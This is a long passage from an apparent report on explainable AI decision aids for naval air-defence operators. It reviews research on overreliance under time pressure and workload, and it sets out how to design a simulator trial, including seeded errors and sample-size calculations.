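*AI interventions as hypothesis cues* argues that explanations can also steer where people look. Under time pressure or heavy load, an explanation may tie people to the model's view of the problem and make errors harder to notice. For instance, an operator who reads that contact 41 is low, closing and silent might check its altitude, course and transponder and find all three as stated. The deadline could then pass before the operator looks at the air route, which holds the evidence that contact 41 may be an airliner. Testers could look for this by recording which readings operators consult.

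### People who usually follow the aid

Average results don't show the large differences between people. Swaroop and colleagues split participants into two equal groups by how often they followed inferior or wrong recommendations. People who overrelied in the first ten minutes tended to do so in the next ten, with or without timers.

Under time pressure, the more reliant group scored higher than people without AI, but not clearly higher than the AI would have scored alone. The less reliant group scored higher than both. This is partly true by definition, because people who follow fewer bad recommendations usually score higher. But the less reliant group still beat both when the researchers formed the groups from the first half of the session and compared scores from the second half.

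On the harder puzzles, with timers running, the more reliant people scored about 55 per cent when the advice came with the puzzle and about 70 per cent when it came after their first answer. The less reliant people showed no clear gain from answering first. These results come from an exploratory analysis of the participants who saw a random mix of arrangements, so they need confirmation.

Identifying overreliers in advance may be difficult. Questionnaires about personality, enjoyment of thinking and performance under pressure did not significantly predict who would overrely. In the smaller experiment, people's reliance in their first shift predicted their later behaviour if that shift had timers, but not otherwise. The second comparison included only 41 people, so it could have missed a weak link. If operators behave like the participants, an instructor who watches them only in quiet exercises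 may not learn which ones stop questioning the aid when busy. The experiments lasted less than an hour, so they cannot show whether overreliance persists for months or whether training can change it.

### Competing tasks

A second task, unlike a deadline, makes the operator decide which job to neglect. Alami, El Iskandarani and Riggs (2025), in *The Effect of Workload and Task Priority on Multitasking Performance*, studied 30 people who controlled simulated uncrewed aircraft while handling several tasks. An AI supported one task with alerts and with simple explanations that gave basic perceptual information. Each person worked under all six combinations of three workload levels and high or low priority for the AI-supported task.

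Higher workload made people worse at the AI-supported task and more reliant on the AI, especially when that task had low priority. They also verified fewer alerts, although many of them were false. Their use of the explanations changed significantly with priority but not with workload.

People verified alerts less as workload rose, but how often they used explanations did not clearly change, so counting explanation use alone could easily miss the problem. People may have kept reading explanations and stopped doing the work needed to check the alerts. Alami and colleagues regard some of the extra reliance as a proper way to shed work, which is fair if the neglected task matters less. For example, a captain who tells the operator to put the radio first should expect less checking of the aid's labels.

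Everyone in that experiment could use explanations, so it does not show whether people would have coped better or worse without them. *Supporting dynamic change detection* compares people with and without a tool that listed recent changes in a situation they were monitoring. Like an explanation, the tool gave people extra information to read, though it did not explain an AI's output. All participants had several tasks to do. Those with the tool rated their mental load at 7.2 on average, compared with 6.3 for those without it. The two groups' ratings of time pressure did not clearly differ. The researchers suspect that participants lacked the mental capacity to make full use of the list, which had been more effective in earlier experiments with a single task.

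The experiment by Patton and colleagues raises the same concern. People searched for a hostile ship among six moving ones, and reading why the aid flagged one as suspicious did not clearly help them. They performed little better on their own after the aid was removed, so they had apparently not used its help to learn the task. Patton and colleagues suggest that transparency may be less useful when the situation keeps changing and mental demands are high, but this remains a hypothesis because the experiment did not compare high demand with low demand.

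These three experiments provide less evidence about competing tasks than the deadline experiments do about time pressure. This gap matters because operators on watch have competing tasks all day, such as answering the radio, but face a countdown only occasionally. None of the three compared people with and without an explanation at both high and low levels of multitasking.

### Harder decisions

Contact 41 would be difficult to classify even with a silent radio and plenty of time, since its behaviour fits both an attacker and an airliner with a broken transponder. Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of difficulty in *Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance*, using images selected for different amounts of visual noise. Their 34 participants had six seconds to choose which of four objects an image showed. They then saw an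 AI's choice and answered again. In half the trials, a heatmap also highlighted the parts of the image that had most influenced the AI. The AI was right about 80 per cent of the time.

The time limit was the same for every image, so the experiment separates difficulty from deadlines. Electrodes on the scalp recorded brain activity during the first answer, from which the researchers calculated an index:

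workload index = theta power at the front of the head ÷ alpha power further back

Theta and alpha are ranges of brain-wave frequency. As a task becomes more demanding, theta power at the front of the brain tends to rise and alpha power further back tends to fall, so the index increases. An algorithm used the readings to sort each person's images into low-workload and high-workload groups. Its sorting matched the researchers' categories for 79 per cent of the images they had classed as easy or hard. The researchers took the readings before the AI's choice appeared, so the readings reflect the difficulty of the image and not the effort of reading a heatmap.

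People working with the AI were more accurate than either people or the AI alone on low-workload images, but less accurate than the AI alone on high-workload images. Their odds of resisting wrong advice on high-workload images were about a tenth of those on low-workload images. At that ratio, someone who resisted wrong advice 90 per cent of the time on low-workload images would resist it about 47 per cent of the time on high-workload ones.

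Participants did not accept significantly more correct advice on the hard images. Zhang and colleagues therefore think that people became inconsistent about when to follow the AI, rather than deciding to trust it whatever it said.

Part of the increase in overreliance probably comes from how the researchers counted it. They counted switching from one wrong answer to a different wrong answer from the AI as overreliance, but did not count cases at all when someone ignored the AI and kept a wrong first answer. People give more wrong first answers on hard images, so this rule adds more cases of overreliance there.

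The heatmaps had no significant effect on reliance or accuracy at either level of workload. Zhang and colleagues point out that a heatmap often highlights a sensible area even when the AI has misidentified the object. Users therefore cannot detect many of the AI's mistakes from the heatmap, even with more time to study it.

### From online volunteers to trained crews

Haduong and Smith's participants were right about 52 per cent of the time before they saw any advice, so they had little knowledge to judge it by. A qualified operator, by contrast, knows how attackers and airliners normally behave. In Swaroop and colleagues' puzzles, anyone could check the explanation against rules on the screen. Contact 41 falls between the two studies, because the operator can confirm the readings but needs knowledge and judgement to decide what they mean.

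Time pressure at work also differs from time pressure in the experiments. Rosbach and colleagues note that pathologists' deadlines usually come from the number of specimens they have to examine, not from a countdown on each image. The operator with seven contacts waiting is in a similar position. People working through a queue have to decide how much time to spend on each item, a decision that participants given one timed case after another did not have to make. Those participants also risked no more than a small bonus, whereas an operator who accepts a wrong label may cause deaths. In the hotel-review experiment, even an 80-cent penalty made people take longer.

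Selection may also matter. Of the 403 people who started Swaroop and colleagues' larger experiment, 75 failed the practice puzzles and did not continue. The rest had a few minutes of training. A navy also selects its operators, but it can train them for months and have them practise busy watches until some checks become routine.

The increase in reliance under a deadline seems likely to occur aboard a ship too, since it appeared among both online volunteers and pathology staff. Its size will probably differ, because the 18-point rise in overreliance came from new puzzles, a particular timer and an AI that often gave inferior advice. Testers should therefore not use that figure as a forecast for a ship.

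There is less evidence on how professionals use explanations when they are busy. Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, tested 11 experts, mostly controller instructors, and 10 students near the end of their training. An algorithm proposed course changes to keep aircraft apart. One display showed only the proposed change, and the other added a heatmap of the alternative routes the algorithm had considered, including unsafe ones.

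Measurements of brain activity indicated lower workload with the heatmap, and controllers were more willing to use the system, whatever their level of expertise. These results are encouraging, but willingness to use a system does not show that people can catch its mistakes. The study also mainly compared displays rather than quiet and busy traffic.

The controllers' heatmap showed which other routes were safe, which controllers would otherwise have to work out themselves. The heatmap that failed to help people identify noisy images showed what had influenced the AI, which people did not need to know to recognise a boat. The difference in results may therefore have more to do with the information in the heatmaps than with the participants' training.

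All these participants also made their decisions alone. On a warship, a colleague could take over the radio or question a label, which might give the operator time to read an explanation. But a colleague who had seen the same persuasive explanation might agree with it, making the operator more confident in a wrong label.

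## When and in what form an operator should get an explanation

An explanation that operators have no time to read during a busy watch could still help them in training or at a debriefing. Designers also have to decide whether the operator should see a recommendation at once, after a delay, or not at all.

### The National Academies' argument

The committee that wrote the National Academies' 2022 report expects explanations to be most useful outside an operator's busiest moments. It argues as follows:

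1. An extensive explanation takes time and attention to absorb.
2. Operators have little of either to spare when workload is high.
3. In fast-moving, time-limited work, explanations will therefore mainly improve operators' mental models of the system, which will help them later.
4. Decisions in the moment will rely mainly on display transparency, the live information about what the system is doing and expects to happen.

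The committee labels steps 3 and 4 as its opinion. It also accepts that explanations can affect a decision directly when people have enough time to review them.

Long explanations take attention. In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, people who read the most persuasive rationales responded much more slowly than the other groups, even though timing began only after the full text had appeared.

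Short explanations may not slow operators down or add to their workload. Mercado and colleagues added an agent's reasoning to a display without doing either. Australia's DST Group, a defence research agency, reviewed five experiments and found no apparent effect of transparency on response time or workload ratings. Only one of the five measured situation awareness, which improved when the display included the agent's reasoning and predictions, but not when it also included uncertainty. DST Group takes this as a sign that too much information may overwhelm operators. Bond and colleagues found that participants did become overwhelmed as transparency increased, with no gain in performance or situation awareness.

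Busy operators have less time to read, but they may keep reading explanations and check less instead, as may have happened in the experiment by Alami and colleagues. This is another reason for designers not to show them long explanations.

The committee cites no experiment to support its opinion that explanations will mainly help later. Tatasciore and Loft's results count against a strict version of that opinion, because a fuller display of an aid's reasoning improved accuracy even when people had only 12 seconds to decide.

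Step 4 doesn't follow from the others, since live information might also be inadequate. A panel description posted by the National Academies gives it some support, mentioning successful systems whose calculations were opaque but which gave users enough context to judge the proposed solution themselves. An operator with a good picture of nearby air routes might similarly judge whether the label "hostile" is right.

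But live information also takes attention. The committee cites one experiment in which information about uncertainty raised workload, and another in which people took longer to decide when an AI system displayed high confidence.

The committee also lists a system's reasons among the things operators need to understand for the system to be transparent. If a live display can show "low altitude, no transponder reply", the committee and someone who favors very short explanations might design almost the same screen. The argument is strong against a paragraph of text beside contact 41, but much weaker against a few words.

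### Before and after the watch

Christopher Miller (not Tim Miller, whose definition of interpretability appears earlier), whose position the National Academies summarise, goes further than the committee. He believes people in demanding military settings will be too overloaded to evaluate an AI system's performance as they work. They would have to learn about the system beforehand, in training, planning and briefings, or afterwards, in debriefings and after-action reviews.

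The best argument for explaining the aid before the watch is that one lesson can apply to many contacts. If a contact arrives every 20 seconds and each explanation takes 6 seconds to read, reading them all would take 72 minutes of a four-hour watch. A half-hour briefing could teach the operator that the aid often mislabels slow aircraft near the coastal airport, and would take no attention away from the radio.

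Clancey (2019), in slides for a human-factors panel, argues that adding an explanation module would not have prevented the Boeing 737 Max 8 from crashing, and blames inadequate methods of design, certification and training. This is his judgement rather than a test result, but it is a useful warning against expecting an explanation during operation to make up for earlier mistakes.

However, a briefing cannot cover events that happen after it, such as the failure of the ship's transponder receiver. It can also go out of date if the aid keeps learning. The National Academies report that Mica Endsley, a researcher on situation awareness, and the US Air Force argue that operators will then be less and less able to predict the aid's behaviour from what they learned in training, so they will need more information in real time.

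For example, the aid might learn to recognise slow airliners but start to mislabel helicopters. An operator trained on the old version would doubt the labels that had improved and trust the ones that had got worse. An operator with no training might do better.

This objection is strongest for aids that change during use. A navy can avoid part of the problem by keeping the aid's version fixed between updates and retraining operators before each one. Even then, conditions can change, and kinds of aircraft may appear that were missing from the aid's training data.

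Endsley argues that operators need current information, while Christopher Miller argues that they may have no time to use it. A short notice before each watch could partly address both concerns by describing only what has changed since the operator last used the aid. The National Academies call for research on ways to convey such changes quickly, starting from people's earlier understanding.

### Explanations on request

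Another option is to let the operator choose when to see an explanation. The operator would then spend no time reading explanations for routine contacts but could still open one for an unusual contact.

*Demand-Driven Transparency for Monitoring Intelligent Agents* (Vered, Howe and colleagues, 2020) compared two ways of presenting an agent's reasoning in a simulation with several vehicles. People either had to step through the explanation in a fixed order or could request the parts they wanted. Requesting information increased their trust in the system, and they performed as well as with the fixed order, or sometimes better.

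Both groups could see the agent's reasoning, so the experiment does not show whether people do better with explanations on request than with a short one already on the screen. Participants' greater trust also does not mean that they became better at recognising wrong advice. The operators who most need an explanation may be the least likely to request one, because someone who wrongly trusts a label has little reason to ask about it.

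The preferences of Coast Guard staff who answer distress calls give some support to this approach. Haque, Lapadula and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI Solutions for the U.S. Coast Guard Command Center*, worked with these staff to design mock-ups of an AI assistant that would suggest questions and answers during a call and show the part of the transcript each answer came from. The staff liked being able to check the source, but suggested removing the live transcript during calls because it could distract or bias them. The mock-ups did not work with real data, so these opinions about the design are not evidence that it improves decisions.

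Whether an explanation should appear automatically or on request probably depends on the job. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) from a user perspective* (2022), a literature review, reports that people using AI drawing tools need information on request because they want to lead the work. Users of autonomous cars need prompt, automatic explanations for quick decisions, with more detail on request.

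The aid could also control when explanations appear. *Adjust for Trust* proposes giving supporting explanations only when the user's trust is low. The hypothesis is that this would reduce underreliance without an equal increase in overreliance. This could suit persuasive explanations, since an operator who already trusts the aid needs no more persuading. But if the aid estimated trust incorrectly, it could withhold the explanation from someone who was right to want it.

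### Making people think before they accept advice

Cognitive forcing means interrupting a quick, habitual decision so that the person thinks about it more carefully. Doctors use checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose. With a decision aid, the interruption can be a delay or a requirement that the operator answer before seeing the aid's advice.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such designs in an online experiment with 199 participants. People looked at a photograph of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. In one forcing design, people had to click a button to see its advice and explanation. In another, they answered before seeing them and could then change their answer. In the third, they waited 30 seconds while the screen showed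 a message that the AI was processing the image. Other participants saw the advice and explanation immediately.

| | No AI | Advice and explanation at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance, but when the AI was wrong, people using them still did much worse than people without AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. A rough calculation from these averages suggests this was because accuracy when the AI was right fell from about 72 to about 67 per cent. The designs may have made people reject some good advice along with the bad.

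People also tended to like and trust a design less if they performed better with it when the AI was wrong. The benefit of forcing was less certain for people who do not enjoy demanding thought. Among people who do, fully correct choices when the AI was wrong rose from 2 to 11 per cent with forcing. Among the others, they rose from 3 to 6 per cent, which could have been due to chance. Both groups clearly improved at the simpler task of finding the right ingredient.

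Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between the three forcing designs, but on a ship their drawbacks would differ greatly. A 30-second wait is impossible if the operator has 15 seconds to decide. On a slower watch, an operator could spend the wait answering the radio instead of thinking about the contact, as the delay intends. Making a decision before seeing the AI's answer also takes time, as it did for people working against timers in the puzzle experiment by Swaroop and colleagues.

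Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, tested other ways of making people reflect. Each of the 108 participants answered 20 questions about planning meals for diabetes. They answered every question alone, then with an AI's suggestion, and finally with one of six kinds of support. Showing the AI's confidence made people more accurate. Asking them to enter their own confidence and estimate the AI's did not clearly help, and neither did AI-generated questions about the suggestion. Chen and colleagues suspect that these two methods demanded too much mental effort.

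The experiment had only 18 people in each group, so it could have missed moderate benefits. The gain from displaying confidence may be partly due to people seeing the same question for a third time. Chen and colleagues report conflicting results for text and visual explanations, so we can't tell from the experiment which is better.

In the experiment, answering before seeing the AI's suggestion gave people only weak protection against its mistakes. In 203 cases, a person's own answer was right and the AI's suggestion was wrong. People changed to a wrong answer in 94 of those cases, or 46 per cent. They might have made even more mistakes if they had seen the suggestion first.

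### Evidence instead of a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Tim Miller argues that cognitive forcing only delays the recommendation, and that the explanation still serves to defend it. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, calls this usual approach "recommend and defend". Miller instead proposes evaluative AI, which helps people test their own ideas.

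An evaluative aid may first remove unlikely options. The person then picks one of the rest, and the aid shows the evidence for and against it. The person can examine other options the same way before deciding. For contact 41, the operator might pick "airliner with a broken transponder" and see that the nearby air route supports this, while the course towards the ship counts against it.

Miller bases the proposal on research into how experts decide. Experts tend to use intuition to find a few likely options, then look for evidence about each. In a study he cites, the trainee anaesthetists who made the best decisions quickly reached a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. Those who only kept an open mind did not do much better than those who fixated on their initial idea.

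Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built such an aid by calculating a weight for each piece of evidence x and each possible answer h:

weight of evidence = log(probability of x if h is true ÷ probability of x if h is false)

A positive weight supports the answer and a negative one counts against it. With invented figures and natural logarithms, the evidence that contact 41 is hostile might look like this:

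| Evidence | Share of attackers | Share of other aircraft | Ratio | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low altitude | 60% | 20% | 3 | +1.10 |
| No transponder reply | 80% | 10% | 8 | +2.08 |
| Near air route | 10% | 50% | 0.2 | −1.61 |
| Total | | | 4.8 | +1.57 |

Together, the pieces of evidence multiply the odds of "hostile" by 4.8. If one contact in five is hostile, the odds rise from 0.25 to 1.2, a probability of about 55 per cent. Le and colleagues suggest that people should be able to discount evidence they know to be irrelevant. An operator who knew the receiver was broken could give the missing reply a weight of zero, which would lower the probability to 13 per cent. Adding weights assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent within each group, which real radar readings may not be.

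Le and colleagues asked people recruited online to judge whether houses had a low, medium or high price. One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence behind it. Another saw only that evidence. A third saw the evidence for and against all three prices, with no prediction.

The third group made better decisions than the other two. It overrelied less than the group that saw the prediction, but underrelied slightly more. Its participants also based their reasoning more on the evidence and less on their own background knowledge, which is worrying if an operator has relevant information that the aid lacks. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) reports that the approach did not increase decision time in this experiment.

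Judging house prices is very different from air defence. Miller recommends evaluative AI for important decisions that people make infrequently and have time to explore, and doubts that it will reduce mental load. The decision about contact 41 is important enough, but an operator who gets a contact every 20 seconds does not have time to explore several options for each one.

The warship's aid would also need more than two labels for evaluative AI to add much. When the only options are "hostile" and "not hostile", evidence against one is evidence for the other, so a feature attribution such as "near air route −7" already gives much the same information. Evaluative AI would add more if the options included an attacker, an airliner with a broken transponder and a patrol aircraft.

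### Applying the options to contact 41

The best arrangement for the warship probably combines several of these approaches, though nobody has tested this combination.

| When | What the operator gets | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Before the watch | A briefing on the aid's known weaknesses and recent changes, with practice on recorded contacts | The lesson may be out of date or not fit the contact. |
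| At the moment of decision, busy watch | The label, the main reading for and against it, and the age of those readings | The operator may accept the reason without checking it. |
| At the moment of decision, quiet watch | A request for the operator's own judgement before the label appears, then fuller evidence on request | The decision takes longer, and the operator may reject more good advice. |
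| After the watch | A replay of selected contacts, with what the aid used and what each contact proved to be | The crew may never learn the true identity of some contacts. |

Before the watch, the operator could learn that the aid's training data included few slow aircraft. When contact 41 appears, the screen could show "no transponder reply" as the main evidence for "hostile" and "near air route" as the main evidence against it. Highlights or symbols would be better than a paragraph if they make checking easier. In the second maze experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues, people overrelied less when the explanation was highlighted on the maze than when it was written out.

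Suppose the ship needs two of the available four minutes to respond to an attack. If the operator takes 30 seconds to form a judgement before seeing the label, that uses a quarter of the remaining two minutes. This may be acceptable on a quiet watch, but it would not be with seven other contacts waiting, so in that case the aid should show the label immediately.

If contact 41 later lands at the airport, the debriefing could show that the aid gave too much weight to the missing reply. The reviewers should also include contacts that the aid labelled correctly, or operators may overestimate how often it is wrong.

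### Evidence that would decide between the options

The different positions make different predictions, and an experiment could support one over another.

| Position | Supporting result | Result against it |
|---|---|---|
| The committee: live information for decisions, explanations for later | Explanations improve later decisions, but only live information helps on a busy watch. | A short explanation improves busy decisions beyond what live information achieves. |
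| Christopher Miller: before and after | Briefed and debriefed operators do as well on a busy watch as those with live information. | They miss mistakes that live information would have revealed. |
| Endsley: real time | After the aid changes, operators with live information notice its new mistakes sooner. | Operators with live information are too busy to notice them. |
| Explanations on request | Operators ask more often when the aid is wrong. | They ask equally often whether it is right or wrong, or stop asking when busy. |
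| Cognitive forcing | Operators accept fewer wrong labels without neglecting the radio. | They reject as much good advice as bad, or fall behind. |
| Evaluative AI | Operators decide better without a label, even with many contacts. | The benefit disappears when decisions are frequent. |

Short online experiments can test some of these predictions, but not the disagreement between Christopher Miller and Endsley. Buçinca and colleagues ran a session of about 15 minutes with a simulated AI that did not learn. Researchers would have to follow trained operators for weeks or months, through at least one change to the aid, to find out how quickly their training went out of date.

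## Designing a trial of explanations with operators

The model statement for the warship's aid sets limits on wrong labels accepted, right labels rejected, missed deadlines and unanswered radio messages. To check whether the aid stays within these limits, testers have to put operators in a simulator, vary what the screen shows and compare the results.

### What each group of operators sees

A trial needs at least three groups of operators, called arms, who all judge the same contacts. One group works without the aid, one sees only the aid's labels, and one sees the labels with explanations. Comparing the last two isolates the effect of the explanations. *Should We Trust (X)AI?* (2020), a guide to designing such experiments, calls a baseline without explanations especially important when it is unclear whether explanations have any influence.

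Another group can see the labels with irrelevant explanations. Suppose the aid labels 90 of every 100 contacts correctly, and the trial gives these invented results.

| Arm | Correct decisions where the aid is right | Correct decisions where the aid is wrong | All correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator alone | 80% | 60% | 78.0% |
| Label only | 95% | 30% | 88.5% |
| Label and irrelevant explanation | 95% | 40% | 89.5% |
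| Label and real explanation | 95% | 50% | 90.5% |

The real explanation reduces acceptance of wrong labels from 70 to 50 per cent. However, operators working alone judge 60 per cent of those contacts correctly. Even with explanations, the aid therefore causes some operators to make mistakes they would have avoided without it. Testers would not see this if they left out the operator-alone arm.

Testers also need the aid's own score, which is 90 per cent here and can be calculated without operators. They cannot predict the combined result from separate tests of the operator and the aid. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, simulated a vehicle crossing a minefield while a drone scanned the road ahead. They compared a person and an AI each working alone with several ways of dividing the work between them. The combined systems' performance did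 not reliably fall between that of the person alone and the AI alone.

### What irrelevant explanations add

An irrelevant explanation looks like a real one but gives the operator no useful information. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, used such explanations to teach chess tactics. When the computer recommended a move, some people read "This move is the most advantageous", which they already knew. Others read a useful reason, such as that the move attacked the king and a rook at once. Shymanski and colleagues argue that nearly any explanation will satisfy users more than none, so doing better than a display without explanations proves little about an explanation's quality.

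For contact 41, an irrelevant explanation might be "The readings match the aid's pattern for hostile contacts." It should be as long as the real explanation and appear in the same place. An explanation copied from another contact would be a worse choice if it mentioned the wrong altitude, because operators would see the mistake and doubt the label.

In the invented results, half of the improvement also appears with the irrelevant explanation. Perhaps having something to read made operators pause before accepting the label, in which case a short delay might help as much. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), however, cites an experiment with the opposite effect, in which uninformative explanations strongly increased people's agreement with an AI classifier. It also notes that very few XAI studies include this kind of comparison.

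*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) used two language models in place of human readers to judge forecasts of a household's electricity use, with and without written explanations. Across five tasks and 2,730 judgements, the explanations did not improve the models' accuracy but raised their stated confidence. The control with irrelevant text indicated that the presence of text caused the rise, regardless of its content. Operators may react differently, but these results are a reason to include the fourth arm.

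### Quiet and busy watches

Every group should work both a quiet watch and a busy one, so that testers can tell whether workload changes how much the explanations help. The CDAO advises measuring workload in both normal and off-normal conditions, so some watches should also include a problem, such as a failed transponder receiver.

Results from one set of conditions may not carry over to another. When Singh and Szajnfarber enlarged the simulated map but kept the same density of mines, the relative performance of some arrangements changed greatly. Testers should therefore vary the number of contacts as well as the radio traffic, and use the operator-alone group to confirm that the busy watch was harder.

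The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets procedures for operational tests of military AI, also lists workload among the things to evaluate, but defines it as how much work the system can handle. A supplier could meet that requirement by showing that the aid can process 200 contacts a minute, without measuring how busy the operator was.

### Letting the aid make mistakes

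A trial cannot measure overreliance if every label is right, so testers have to include wrong labels deliberately. This practice is known as seeding errors.

The best source of mistakes for the trial is the aid itself. If testers run it on 5,000 recorded contacts whose identities they know, and it is right 90 per cent of the time, they will have about 500 real mistakes to choose from, each with the explanation the aid produced. If testers instead changed right labels to wrong ones by hand, they would also have to invent the explanations, which might be more or less convincing than real ones. Raees and Papangelis found that 7 of the 22 reliance studies they reviewed used a simulated AI.

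A random sample of the 500 mistakes would keep the usual mix of cases, such as slow airliners, helicopters and contacts with faulty readings. If testers chose only the most obvious mistakes, operators would catch a larger share of them in the trial than they would at sea.

It is harder to decide how often the aid should be wrong. A high error rate makes the trial much shorter. If the trial needs ten wrong labels per operator and a contact arrives every 20 seconds, an aid that is wrong 2 per cent of the time would need 500 contacts, which would take nearly three hours. At 10 per cent, 100 contacts would take 33 minutes, and at 30 per cent, 34 contacts would take 11 minutes.

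Making labels wrong more often in the trial than at sea also changes how operators behave. In the earlier example, a full check lost the operator 8 points and gained only 6 on average. If three labels in ten were wrong instead of one, it would gain 18, so operators who would skip the check at sea would have good reason to do it in the trial. Participants in the study by Gegoff and colleagues also rejected more wrong advice when the aid was less reliable.

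Testers should keep the error rate close to the one they expect at sea, even if that means longer or repeated sessions. If that is impossible, they can run a small extra group at the realistic rate to see how much behaviour changes.

The order of the mistakes matters too, because an operator may trust the aid less after catching one. Singh and Szajnfarber's simulation assumed that a person approving the AI's decisions would demand less confidence from it after each correct decision and more after the vehicle hit a mine. This is not a finding about people, but it is plausible enough that testers should put the mistakes at the same points in every arm. They should also tell operators the true identity of a contact only when the crew would learn it at sea.

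### How many decisions and operators

Suppose operators accept 70 per cent of wrong labels without explanations, and the testers want to be able to detect a fall to 50 per cent. They accept a 5 per cent risk of finding a difference when there is none, in either direction, and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real fall of this size, which is called 80 per cent power. If every decision were independent, the number of wrong-label decisions needed in each arm would be

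n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two acceptance rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5 per cent risk, and 0.84 to the 80 per cent power.

n = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.25) ÷ 0.04 = 90.2, so 91 decisions per arm

But decisions by the same operator are not independent. Someone who has accepted four wrong labels is more likely than average to accept a fifth. The intraclass correlation, written ρ, measures how alike one person's decisions are, from 0 if knowing who decided is no help in predicting the decision to 1 if each person always decides the same way. When each operator makes m decisions, testers multiply n by

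design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With ten wrong labels per operator and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. Each arm then needs 90.2 × 1.9 = 171.3 decisions, which rounds up to 172 and requires 18 operators. A trial with four arms would need 72 operators.

Longer sessions reduce this number only up to a point. The middle column assumes that one label in ten is wrong.

| Wrong labels per operator | Contacts per operator | Operators per arm |
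|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 91 |
| 5 | 50 | 26 |
| 10 | 100 | 18 |
| 20 | 200 | 14 |
| 50 | 500 | 11 |

Even if each operator handled thousands of contacts, the trial would need 10 operators per arm, because more decisions by the same people add little information about how other operators behave. The correlation of 0.1 between decisions by the same operator is a guess until someone runs a pilot. If it were 0.3, a trial with ten wrong labels per operator would need 34 operators per arm. The formula also slightly underestimates the number needed for small groups, so recruiting a few extra people makes sense.

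These figures apply to each watch separately, so an operator who works both a quiet and a busy watch needs ten wrong labels on each. Testing whether explanations help less on the busy watch takes far more data. If explanations reduced acceptance of wrong labels from 70 to 50 per cent on the quiet watch but only from 70 to 60 per cent on the busy one, testers would need about 713 independent decisions in each of the four conditions to detect the difference in benefit.

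Contacts vary, just as operators do. In a trial with only ten wrong labels, one that fools nearly every operator can distort the results. Testers can give different operators different selections of wrong labels, matched across the arms, and analyse the results with a mixed-effects model, which allows each operator and each contact to have its own baseline. Lukassen and colleagues used this kind of model because the same forecasts appeared under every condition.

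### Representative crews

The CDAO warns against "golden crews", meaning hand-picked people who perform better than the operators who will use the system. A golden crew could make the explanations look unnecessary by catching most mistakes without them, or make them look better than they are by understanding them unusually fast. Testers should choose participants at random from the operators who will use the aid, including recent trainees and people near the end of a long shift. Participants should get only the training that the navy will give every operator.

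Published experiments are a poor guide to who should take part. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 studies used people without relevant expertise. The studies averaged about 309 participants, far more than most navies could assemble, but a trial of that size with members of the public cannot show what a trained operator would notice.

Incentives can also distort the results. In a pilot of their chess experiment, Shymanski and colleagues paid a bonus only for puzzles solved without errors, and found that people took less care once they had made a mistake. They then made each error cost only part of the bonus. A naval exercise that counted as a failure once an operator misjudged one airliner could likewise make the operator less careful for the rest of the watch.

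### Practice and the order of conditions

Operators improve as they get used to a simulator. If everyone used the labels alone in the morning and the explanations in the afternoon, testers might credit the explanations with an improvement that came from practice, or miss a real benefit because the operators were tired. Practice watches before the trial reduce the problem, and randomly assigning operators to arms makes any remaining effect similar in every group.

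In a crossover design, each operator works in more than one arm. This needs fewer people, because each operator serves as their own comparison. The design effect becomes

1 + (m − 1) × ρ − m × η

where η is the correlation between one operator's decisions in different arms. If η is 0.1, the same as ρ, the design effect for ten wrong labels per arm falls to 0.9, and nine operators could complete both the label-only and the explanation arms. If η is 0.05, the trial would need 13. Two separate groups would require 36 operators. Nine people are too few to represent a navy, though, and the approximation is rough with so small a number.

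Testers have to balance the order of the arms in a crossover trial. With two arms, half the operators start with each. With four arms, A to D, testers can use the orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB, in which each arm appears once in every position and follows every other arm once.

Balancing does not stop people from carrying what they learn in one arm into the next. An operator may learn from the explanations that the aid misjudges slow aircraft, then use that knowledge when the screen shows only the label. The label-only arm would then look better than it should, and the explanations less useful. In the experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, people kept working faster after their timers were removed, so a busy watch could affect a quiet one that follows it.

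For the warship's aid, the safest plan is probably to give each operator only one version of the display but have everyone work both watches, on different days and in random order. A navy with very few operators may have to use a crossover and accept some carry-over.

### Combining behaviour, surveys and interviews

The CDAO recommends combining behavioural measures with surveys and interviews, because each can partly make up for the weaknesses of the others. Testers could record which labels operators accept or reject, how long they take to decide, which radio messages they answer and which sensor readings they open. Operators could fill in a short workload questionnaire after each watch. Interviews could wait until after the last watch, so that the questions don't change how operators use the display.

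Operators may rate the explanations highly but accept as many wrong labels as before. In that case, testers use the behavioural results to decide whether the aid passes, because the model statement concerns decisions. They might also learn from the interviews that operators read only the first words of each explanation, which would give the developer something to fix.

Test pilots already use rating scales such as the Bedford workload scale, but Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025) reports that nobody has developed one for testing aircraft with AI. It also says that ratings on the existing scales depend on the pilot's skill and alertness. Random assignment also helps with this problem, because the arms then differ in operator skill only by chance.

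Many experiments ask people for an answer before showing them the AI's advice, then let them change it. Raees and Papangelis found this design in 20 of their 22 studies. It lets testers see directly whether the advice corrected a mistake or caused one. But the warship's aid shows its label immediately, and making operators answer first could itself reduce overreliance. The main trial should therefore show the label immediately too, and testers can use the operator-alone group to estimate what people would have decided without it.

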